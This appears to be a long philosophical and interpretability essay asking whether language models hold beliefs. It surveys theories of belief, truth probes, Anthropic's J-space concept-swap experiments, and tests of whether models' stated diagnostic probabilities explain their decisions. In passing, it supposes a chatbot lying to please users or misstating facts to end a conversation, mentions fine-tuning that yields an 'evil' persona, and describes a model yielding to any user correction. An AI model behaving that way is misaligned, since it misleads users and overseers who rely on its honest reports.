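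This is good evidence of representation, though it is uneven. Othello-GPT handles only one game, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that legal moves are rather like grammatical sentences, so representing a board may fall short of representing a physical world. A representation is also not yet a belief. A chatbot might represent the pharmacy's closing time accurately and still write "six" to one customer and "seven" to another who phrased the question differently. For a representationalist, whether language models have beliefs therefore depends on how they use their representations. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists use as a criterion for inner beliefs, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

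### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Dispositionalists define belief by what the believer is prone to do. In Robert Stalnaker's version, a person who believes something is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if that belief and their other beliefs were true. If the pharmacy closes at six, as the woman believes, she will get her tablets by leaving at half past five. A neighbour who shares her belief but doesn't need tablets stays at home.

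A belief may also produce no outward behaviour for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. He would speak if the political climate changed, and many dispositionalists would also count what he says silently to himself as a sign of the belief.

Stalnaker's formula nearly implies that a thermostat has beliefs, since turning on the heat would satisfy a desire for warmth if the room were cold. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) accept a similar result for simple learning programs that respond to their surroundings in ways that promote their goals. Dispositionalists can exclude thermostats, which have only one kind of response, by requiring a wider pattern that includes surprise at being wrong and a readiness to accept what follows from the belief.

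A language model has a very wide range of responses, but by itself it can only produce text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore concentrate on language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a way to act. In a simulated town called Smallville, software records each agent's observations in plain English and passes the important ones to a language model, which writes a plan for the day. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like.

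Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes something when its memory file contains a sentence to that effect, and that the sentence counts as a belief because of what it leads the agent to say and do. This makes the agent's beliefs unusually easy to inspect, if the language model uses the file properly. If the file gives the party's date as the 14th but the model keeps planning for the 13th, the agent lacks the disposition to act on that sentence.

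Wide dispositionalists include experiences in the pattern. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that full belief includes dispositions to behave, to reason and to have certain experiences, such as feeling surprised on finding the pharmacy open at seven. The woman has all three kinds of disposition. A thermostat has none of the experiences, and a language model has them only if it is conscious. On Schwitzgebel's view, a language model that behaves and reasons in the right ways but isn't conscious is a borderline believer. Two dispositionalists who agree about everything a language model does could therefore still disagree about whether it fully believes anything.

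### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationists ask what an observer would have to suppose to make sense of someone's behaviour. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. An observer can use the laws of physics, as when calculating a diver's path to the water. She can consider what something is for, as when predicting that an alarm clock will ring. Or she can take what Dennett called the intentional stance, attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will act rationally on them. In his view, to have beliefs is to behave in complex ways that the intentional stance captures simply and fairly accurately. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and must work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together.

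The woman's neighbours can predict her trip to the pharmacy without knowing anything about her brain. We can also describe a thermostat as wanting a warm room, but we can predict its behaviour just as well from a wiring diagram. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Dennett's reply that attributing beliefs or desires to a system counts only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Dennett accepted that a sophisticated chess program could pass this test.

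Chatbots look more like the chess program than the thermostat. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe how Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply interpretationism to them. Goldstein and Lederman start from the fact that attributing beliefs and desires to language models helps people predict what the models do. They require the attributed beliefs and desires to be coherent and fairly simple, which is sensible because an interpreter can fit any behaviour by adding enough strange beliefs. They conclude that the model as a whole fails this test for being a believer, because no single set of beliefs and desires predicts everything it does. They look instead for a believer smaller than the whole model, without dividing the system too finely.

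A slight change in a question can make a language model give a very different answer. Murray Shanahan and others argue that this makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any unified goal. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, some of which are lies.

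The first reply accounts for differences between conversations, but not for a chatbot contradicting itself within one. The second reply needs independent evidence about what pleases the user. Without it, an interpreter can explain any answer afterwards as an attempt to please, so the theory predicts nothing.

Goldstein and Levinstein found some signs of planning in experiments with bargaining games. In one game, a player proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had previously played the responder, and GPT-4 tended to ask for less as responder if it had previously played the proposer. They judged the evidence suggestive but not decisive. Both models are now old, so this part of their conclusion is the most likely to be out of date. Newer tests of whether a model's stated probabilities explain its choices are directly relevant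 to it.

### The argument from ordinary conversation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. They start from what people notice when they use ChatGPT, and think it is a mistake to start from a theory of belief. On their account, when someone asks for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers it. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They add that answering is an action, so it involves intentions and goals.

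Cappelen and Dever offer each step as evidence that ChatGPT has beliefs, not as a definition of belief. Philosophers have imagined systems that behave like people but have no minds. Cappelen and Dever reply that the bare possibility of such a system does not weaken their evidence. They compare it to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, where the bare possibility that he is innocent does not make him any less likely to be the murderer. A sceptic must name something that people have and ChatGPT lacks, and show that belief requires it. Pointing to ChatGPT's mistakes is not enough, because children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that children have no beliefs.

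Much of the argument depends on how reliably people recognise minds. Cappelen and Dever put this reliability at well over 99%, since people hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object. They do not think ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned replies, undermines this estimate, because any illusion that it had a mind soon wore off.

But people earned that record when only other people could converse fluently. Developers now train language models to reproduce the text that people write, so fluency no longer distinguishes people from machines and is much weaker evidence of a mind. Cappelen and Dever consider whether people detect something that merely accompanies minds, and reply that readers attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. That suggests that people don't rely on a human body as their cue, but they may still rely on fluent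 language. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with earlier critics that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions.

Cappelen and Dever also reject atomism, the position that a system might answer questions without having any other mental qualities. McCarthy's policy of ascribing such qualities one at a time allows for atomism. Cappelen and Dever argue that if Claude can name the capital of Spain without knowing what it is, its long run of correct answers looks like a fluke. But a pocket calculator also gives a long run of correct answers, and its circuits explain them without our having to suppose that it knows arithmetic. Inferring knowledge from answers therefore requires some idea of what produced them, and Cappelen and Dever had hoped to do without such details.

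### Is it only continuing the text?

Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022) makes the best-known case for caution about saying that language models believe things. According to Shanahan, someone who asks a language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given how people write. He accepts "believes" as casual shorthand, but argues that belief about the world, in the full sense, requires the ability to revise one's beliefs in light of evidence from the world, and that a bare language model has nothing to check its words against.

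Cappelen and Dever's reply is similar to Scott Alexander's defence of next-token predictors. They accuse many sceptics of a "Just an X" fallacy, like concluding that a hundred-dollar bill has no value because it is just dyed cotton and linen.

Sceptics also suspect that models have merely memorised their answers. Goldstein and Levinstein respond by citing a network trained to do modular addition, the kind of sum in which five hours after ten o'clock is three. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After much more training it did well on new ones too, because it had learned a general method that places numbers around a circle. Researchers also withheld about a quarter of possible Othello games from Othello-GPT's training, and it played those as well as the rest.

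These replies answer the claim that predicting text rules out belief, but they don't answer Shanahan's point about evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein respond to that point by noting that a model adapts to examples and corrections during a conversation. Its weights stay fixed, but its internal activity changes. They compare this to the difference between a standing belief, which a person has even while asleep, and an occurrent one, which is in her mind at the moment. A language model might have occurrent beliefs that respond to evidence and standing representations that do not.

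Cappelen and Dever give the example of ChatGPT naming the wrong author for a book, then thanking the user who corrects it and changing its answer. The change would be a response to evidence only if the model also resisted false corrections. Otherwise, it is adjusting to the user regardless of who wrote the book.

### The demand for a link to the world

In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a brilliant octopus taps the cable that people on two islands use to exchange messages. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to imitate one of them. Then one islander describes a catapult she has invented. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus cannot understand what she means, because it has never seen anything on the islands. They argue that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

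Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the link to the world may be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes a model's internal activity. A barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading; a drop in air pressure causes both. A sufficiently clever octopus could also form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They do not decide whether the octopus could represent a catapult. They point out that many models now process images as well as text, so an objection to text-only systems would not apply to those models.

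Images link a model directly to some things, such as a pharmacy door in a photograph, but most of what it writes is about things it has encountered only in text. That alone cannot rule out belief, because few people who believe that Neptune has rings have seen them. Whether belief also requires a body is a separate question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Steffen Koch holds that a name in a chatbot's answer refers to someone because a chain of communication connects it to the people who wrote the training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this explanation but argues that the output still has meaning because of the intentions behind the system's design. Lederman and Mahowald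 (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text can inherit its meaning from human writing, but argue that this idea cannot easily explain how a model could refer to something new.

None of these accounts of meaning is enough to establish belief, since a printed timetable has meaning but no beliefs. Conversely, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who reads French aloud without understanding it still has beliefs, even if her French sentences don't express them.

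### The demand for consciousness

In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie denies that ChatGPT has emotions or typical beliefs and desires. Other sceptics would make consciousness a condition of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that few theories of belief require it. They argue that if advanced aliens arrived, people could learn that the aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their argument, partly because they doubt that the word "consciousness" refers to a single thing.

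Even in dreamless sleep, the woman believes that the pharmacy closes at six, so belief does not require a feeling at every moment. A wide dispositionalist can accept this, because his view requires only that she be disposed to feel surprised if she turns out to be wrong. But he has to explain what the feeling adds. Suppose somebody stopped, checked the sign, corrected her neighbour and planned a different trip next time, all without feeling anything. Her beliefs would guide her as well as anyone's. A wide dispositionalist may answer that such a person is barely imaginable, or that feelings matter to belief whether or not they improve performance. Neither answer gives an experimenter much to test in a machine, unless there is an independent test for consciousness.

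### Who would hold the belief

In the sentence "ChatGPT believes that the patient is allergic to penicillin", "ChatGPT" could refer to several things. The model is the trained weights, which thousands of people may be using at once. A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running those weights. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the hardware is. A persona is the character that the system presents, such as a helpful assistant.

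Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model itself because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles several conversations at once.

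Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which follows the conversation even if the company switches models partway through. Beckmann and Butlin argue instead for the virtual instance, so on their view a conversation that passes between two models involves two minds, if any.

Jonathan Birch (2025) rejects both. He argues that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, so the lasting partner that users seem to meet is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores internal results for each earlier token, as lists of numbers that later steps can use. In "Michael Jordan plays", for example, one step can combine "Michael" with "Jordan" and retrieve a link to basketball, which a later step uses to predict the next word. Beckmann and Butlin count the connections from earlier steps to a single prediction in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers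 with 8 channels each. With 100 earlier tokens, there are 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

The same model can rebuild all those stored numbers from the transcript, so Birch could say that they add nothing to the transcript and the weights, however many there are. Beckmann and Butlin have a better argument, which is that the stored numbers let a conclusion from one step influence the next, as a person's memory does. A different model could not normally use them and would have to process the transcript from the start, which favours virtual instances over threads.

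Personas complicate the choice. A model trained further to write insecure code can start to behave like an "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also found directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to such characters. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates, one that ties the mind to a persona and an instance, and another that ties it to a persona and a model. They consider neither easy to dismiss.

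Which entity holds a belief may depend on the belief. If a user mentions her penicillin allergy, the information affects that conversation but no other conversation with the same model, unless some program passes it on, so the natural holder is a virtual instance. The fact that penicillin is an antibiotic is available in every conversation because it is in the weights. If a user asks the system to play a medieval physician who recommends bleeding for a fever, the character endorses the treatment, but the same conversation may show after the role-play ends that the system represents bleeding as harmful. Saying "the AI believes in bleeding" would confuse the persona with the instance. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single way of counting minds will be correct for every purpose.

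### Human belief is unsettled too

Schwitzgebel developed his account partly for people who neither clearly believe something nor clearly fail to believe it. A man who is slowly forgetting his childhood dentist's name might say it at once at 40, only recognise it in a list at 60, and pick it out about half the time at 70. There is no particular age at which he stops believing that this was the dentist's name. Similarly, a nurse might sincerely say that two brands of painkiller are equally good but always choose the more expensive one for her own children. She has some of the dispositions of a person who believes the brands are equally good and some of a person who doesn't. For Schwitzgebel, there need be no further fact, beyond those dispositions, about whether she really believes it.

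If a chatbot gives the right closing time under one wording and the wrong one under another, that inconsistency cannot by itself show that it has no beliefs, any more than the nurse's does. But the nurse's worry about her children likely explains her behaviour, which will probably recur when she is worried again. If trivial changes in wording flip a chatbot's answer, an interpreter has much less basis for attributing a belief to it. Dennett and Davidson allow that even for people, two incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, and that no fact would then make one of them correct.

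The eliminativists Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that everyday talk of beliefs and desires belongs to an old theory of the mind, which neuroscience may replace as astronomy replaced the theory of celestial spheres. The philosopher Stephen Stich defended a similar view in 1983 and later moderated it. If eliminativists are right, neither people nor machines have beliefs, though everyone might go on using the word.

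Dennett compares beliefs to the equator, which people can use to say true things about where countries are even though there is no line on the ground. If beliefs are real in that way, "the chatbot believes that the pharmacy closes at six" can be true even if the chatbot stores no sentence saying so. It would be false if the chatbot's answers and actions did not fit that belief.

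## Looking for beliefs inside the network

A chatbot's answers are only indirect evidence of what it represents, because post-training shapes them too. But researchers can read and change every number inside a language model, which nobody can do with a person's brain. If beliefs are inner representations, as representationalists hold, researchers can look for them there. The most exact results so far are about "belief" in the engineer's sense, which is much narrower than the philosopher's.

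### Belief states

To an engineer, a belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of a process, given the observations so far. Suppose a landlord has put either an old boiler or a new one behind a locked door, and his tenant considers the two equally likely. The old boiler knocks on 90% of mornings and the new one on 20%. On the first morning, she hears a knock. The probability of an old boiler that knocks was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability of a new boiler that knocks was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Her probability for the old boiler should now be

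0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82.

If the next morning is silent, she starts from 0.82 and 0.18, multiplies each by that boiler's chance of silence (0.1 and 0.8), and again divides by the total. Her probability for the old boiler falls to 0.36. If the landlord sometimes swaps the boilers overnight, she must also account for the chance of a swap. A process like this, in which an unseen state changes with fixed probabilities and produces signals, is a hidden Markov model.

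Predicting such a process well requires keeping track of more than the probabilities for the next signal. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. Someone who joins partway and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees 1 then 0 cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give the next digit a 50% chance of being 1. But the first observer knows that the digit after that will be 0, while the second should give it a 75% chance of being 1. A predictor that ignored this difference would make worse predictions one step later.

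Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, only to predict the next token from sources like this. In one source, three hidden states produced the tokens A, B and C. For every possible input sequence, the researchers calculated the ideal belief state and recorded 64 numbers from the network's final layer. They then fitted a linear equation to estimate the belief state's three probabilities from those 64 numbers. The ideal belief states form a fractal when plotted on a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The estimates closely reproduced this fractal.

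Linear equations of this kind can mislead, as they did with brain recordings that seemed to show people predicting words, but the controls here are reassuring. The fractal emerged only gradually during training, so it was not simply present in the input. An equation fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers paired the activity with the wrong belief states, the equation placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

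Another source produced two random digits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-digit probabilities, R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information about digits after the next one, but this information was spread across layers, and the researchers had to combine the layers to find it.

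Shai and colleagues report that Keenan Pepper found the same patterns in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward. They also suggest that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a belief state, since the position determines which moves can follow. Extending the test to ordinary language is much harder. Their sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while a language model can have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Nobody can list the hidden states behind everything people write, so researchers have no ideal belief state to compare with the network's activity. Shai and colleagues also expect that a network would have to compress the belief state for ordinary language.

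A belief state need not be a belief in the philosopher's sense, even if a network tracks it perfectly. The hidden states are those of whatever produces the text, including the author. After a page that recommends bleeding for a fever, a good predictor assigns a high probability to a medieval author and predicts more text of the same kind. This belief state can be accurate about the author without containing anything about whether bleeding helps. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether their networks use the distributions to carry out the updates. Even that might not make them beliefs, since a satellite navigation system uses its distribution over a car's possible positions, and few people would say that it believes the car is on the bridge.

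### Training a classifier to detect truth

Researchers use truth probes to look for an internal mark of whether a sentence is true, which is closer to what philosophers mean by belief. They collect sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", label each one true or false, and run them through a language model. They record the activity at the last token in one layer and train a classifier to predict the labels from it, as the Othello probe predicted the contents of the board's squares. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains something that separates the true ones from the false ones.

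Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss three early attempts to find beliefs in language models. Burns and colleagues (2022) used no labels and searched for a pattern that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as a consistent believer would. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on sentences labelled true or false and achieved high accuracy. Marks and Tegmark (2023) subtracted the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones and treated the difference as a direction of truth.

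Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. Training the classifiers on some other negated sentences did not fix this. The method of Burns and colleagues also did worse when the wording of negations changed. The classifiers had apparently learned something that coincided with truth in the original sentences, perhaps whether the words often occur together, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" do with or without a "not".

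Adding negations to the training sentences removes only one such coincidence. Researchers need sentences whose truth is settled, and most of these are also easy to verify online and widely believed. A classifier that detects "most Westerners believe this" would do well on them. It would also pass a consistency test much of the time, because people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. Truth and common belief can differ on disputed questions, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins. A doctor might most want to know what a model represents on these questions, but researchers have no agreed labels for them.

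### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The first is accuracy on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard, even though people with bad evidence can have false beliefs, for two reasons. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well, and an interpreter has to start with obvious cases, just as someone learning an unknown language starts with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. The classifiers met this standard on Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences, but not when the set included negations.

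Coherence requires the measured beliefs to be consistent with one another. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a statement and its negation should get opposite verdicts. Burns and colleagues built their method around coherence, but the method still failed when Herrmann and Levinstein reworded the sentences.

A representation is uniform if the same way of reading it works across different subjects. Marks and Tegmark's results count against uniformity, because the direction of truth for statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated. One of their hypotheses was that models represent truth separately for different types of statement. But belief probably doesn't require uniformity. A woman whose brain stored her beliefs about cities differently from her beliefs about numbers would still have beliefs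 about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call the standard pragmatic, since without it researchers could not apply a probe to new subjects. They allow that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense.

Finally, the model must use the representation as one uses a belief. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether statements were true while editing its activity along the direction they identified with truth. They reported that the edits could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence than a classifier's accuracy, because a classifier can detect information that the model never uses. But the test covers only judging statements, and a belief should also affect the model's answers to questions that aren't about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine someone going out in the rain who asks whether to take an umbrella,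 a newspaper or an apple. If editing the activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" makes the model recommend the newspaper, the model was using that representation to give advice.

Such tests are hard to generalise because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, an honest adviser and a liar both benefit from true beliefs, but they give different answers. None of the three early methods meets all four standards, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that if no representation meets them all, it would probably not be very useful to describe language models as having beliefs.

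### From concepts to propositions

A truth probe starts with a sentence that a researcher has chosen, so it cannot discover which propositions a model is relying on when it writes an answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls for methods that can. His long-term goal is "thought logging", which would record the most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes in a system over time. If a chatbot told a customer that the pharmacy closes at six, such a log might show that the chatbot represented the closing time as seven and had the goal of ending the conversation.

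Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts would not be enough to tell what a system believes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, aim to cause one, or suppose one has happened in order to work out what would follow.

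He compares the project to a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, had only behaviour to go on. Researchers who have a network's weights and activity are in the position Lewis imagined, but they still cannot write the log because they have no reliable way to translate those numbers into propositions.

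Many beliefs are inactive at any given moment. Chalmers expects a network's active judgements to be in its activity and its inactive beliefs to be in its weights, so a log based on activity alone would miss most of what the system believes. The everyday categories of belief and desire may also be too crude for machines. Chalmers therefore allows "generalized" attitudes, which can include map-like representations as well as sentence-like ones, and which even a thermostat plausibly has. Researchers can then proceed without first settling whether machines have minds, but an entry in the log would not by itself show that a system believes something in the ordinary sense.

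### Contents that a model can report

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described a method that finds active concepts without anyone choosing a proposition in advance (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculate how a small change in activity at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later, and average the result over a thousand texts. This gives them a pattern of activity for each token that generally makes the model more likely to produce it. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of slopes it uses. The J-space is their name for the activity that a few of these patterns can account for.

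In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby". Some connection between these patterns and the model's answers is expected, because the method selects patterns for their effect on output. To check whether the patterns matter more than the rest of the activity, the researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside made up 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

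The model also uses these patterns to reason. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it represents "spider" partway through its layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animal worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number, and that the swaps didn't work merely because the spider pattern contains some of the pattern for "8".

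A belief about France should help answer questions about its capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes one swap from "France" to "China" that changed all of these answers correctly. But in the full results, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts whose patterns were weak to begin with, so the lens may have missed the representation the model was using.

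In one test on a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with its pattern for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for the character count that Claude uses to decide where to break a line. When the model was only continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping number patterns did not move the break. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

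It's hard to say what the edited model believes about the Spanish passage. Its reports and inferences fit the belief that the passage is in French, but its writing fits the belief that the passage is in Spanish. Schwitzgebel could treat this like the case of the nurse who calls two painkillers equally good but always buys the expensive one. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two neuroscientists note that a visual illusion can change what people say they see without necessarily changing how they move their hands. Since people show related splits, the split alone is a poor reason to deny that the model has beliefs, though a theory of belief has to say which of the effects matter most.

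These experiments provide much broader evidence of use than the early truth probes did, but they do not provide Chalmers's log. Gurnee and colleagues concede that finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model combines them, and the lens does not show whether the model believes, supposes or wants something. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its results. They also do not claim that everything important passes through the J-space.

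The comparison with the human mind rests on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised brain processes work outside awareness and that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it widely. In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find strong evidence that some of a language model's representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single connected stream, because each might have its effects through separate mechanisms. Anthropic ran the original experiments on its own models, so outside checks are valuable. It reports that Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

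### Comparable representations in brains

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of workspace theory, describe what happens when a sight or sound becomes strong enough for a person to notice. About 250 milliseconds after it appears, brain activity suddenly grows and spreads across many regions, while activity from an unnoticed stimulus soon dies away. Signals looping between regions then keep the content active. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. People can also hold only three or four items in mind, compared with about 25 active words in the J-space. Many of those words belong to the same idea, though, and a later analysis found about six separate ideas.

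This research concerns what is in someone's mind at a particular moment, not standing beliefs. A burst of activity when a woman notices the sign on the pharmacy door does not show how her brain stores the closing time afterwards. Researchers also cannot swap one thought for another in a person, as Gurnee and colleagues did with soccer and rugby in a language model. Dehaene and Naccache say this experiment "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They also consider it an open question whether the brain represents conscious contents with particular cells or, as language models do, with overlapping patterns across many cells.

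People have never had to meet the standards that Herrmann and Levinstein set for machines. We attribute beliefs to each other from speech and behaviour, and did so successfully long before anyone could record brain activity. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, but they ask for internal evidence from language models because a model's behaviour is more limited than a person's and its insides are easier to examine.

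Belief states in the engineer's sense are also hard to establish from human behaviour. The woman who reaches for a glass on a dark shelf would settle on 13 centimetres whether her brain combined two probability distributions or had learned to trust touch three times as much as memory, without representing a distribution. To repeat Shai and colleagues' test on her, researchers would need a task whose hidden states they knew, recordings from enough of the relevant brain cells, and controls for what the sights and sounds alone could explain. To show that she used the distribution, they would also have to change the recorded activity and see whether she reached somewhere else.

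## Testing whether stated probabilities explain decisions

People often judge what someone believes by comparing her words with her actions. If a doctor says certain patients are very unlikely to have pneumonia but treats all of them for it, her colleagues may conclude that she thinks it is more likely than she admits, or that she is very afraid of missing a case. Researchers can make the same comparison for a language model without looking inside it. They ask the model for a probability, ask it separately for a decision, and check whether a single reasonably sensible agent could have given both answers.

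If a stated probability is the agent's belief, it should reflect all the information about the outcome that the agent uses to decide, and it should guide the agent's choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turn these two requirements into tests. Neither test requires researchers to know how bad the agent considers each kind of error.

### Decisions that reveal more than the probability

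Suppose a doctor gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. Her estimates are perfectly calibrated. But suppose 20 of the 40 patients she treated had the disease, compared with only 10 of the 60 she didn't treat. Then she chose whom to treat using information that her stated probabilities didn't reflect, perhaps how pale the patients looked.

Let *p* be the stated probability, *a* the action and θ the patient's condition, which is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The stated probability is sufficient if

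Pr(θ = 1 | *p*, *a*) = Pr(θ = 1 | *p*).

Once we know the stated probability, learning what the agent did should not help us predict who is ill. An erratic doctor can pass this test. If she had picked 40 of the 100 patients at random, about 30% of those she picked and about 30% of the rest would have been ill.

Yamin and colleagues used real patient records for two diagnosis tasks, structural heart disease and diabetes. For two others, fever in children and colic in crying babies, they used probability networks that a pediatrician had built. They tested DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning it writes before answering. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The models gave a probability in one conversation and made a decision in another, so the stated probability could not influence the decision. For each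 decision, the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

Sufficiency failed in all 16 pairings of a model with a task. To measure how much information the stated probabilities omitted, the researchers trained a program to predict illness from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced squared error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 at high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek, 6.2% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. The average reduction was 16.3% for heart disease but only 2.1% for fever, and in several pairings the action did not measurably improve the predictions. For the stronger models, then, the stated probability contained most of the information in their decisions.

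A model can fail this test without hiding anything. When the researchers repeated a prompt, the stated probability typically varied by about ten percentage points. If the stated probability and the decision both depend on a steadier estimate, a single stated probability will be a noisy measure of that estimate, and the decision will give some further information about it. An honest person whose answers vary from day to day would fail for the same reason.

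The test also assumes that a given error is equally harmful for every patient. A doctor might treat older people at lower probabilities because a missed disease would harm them more. If she also underestimates how much age raises the risk, we could learn more about who is ill from her treatment decisions than from her stated probabilities, even though she reported her beliefs honestly. The researchers have good reason to exclude such variation, because any set of choices could be explained if the harm of an error were free to change from case to case.

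### Choices that follow the stated risk

If a doctor can only treat or not treat, she should treat at least as often when her stated probability is higher. Deferral complicates this, since a sensible agent might defer most often at middling probabilities. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a value *d*, which is how much better the action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Let *q*ₐ(*p*) be the share of cases with stated probability *p* in which the agent takes action *a*. For any higher probability *p*′, the average value of its choices must not fall:

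Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′) *d*ₐ.

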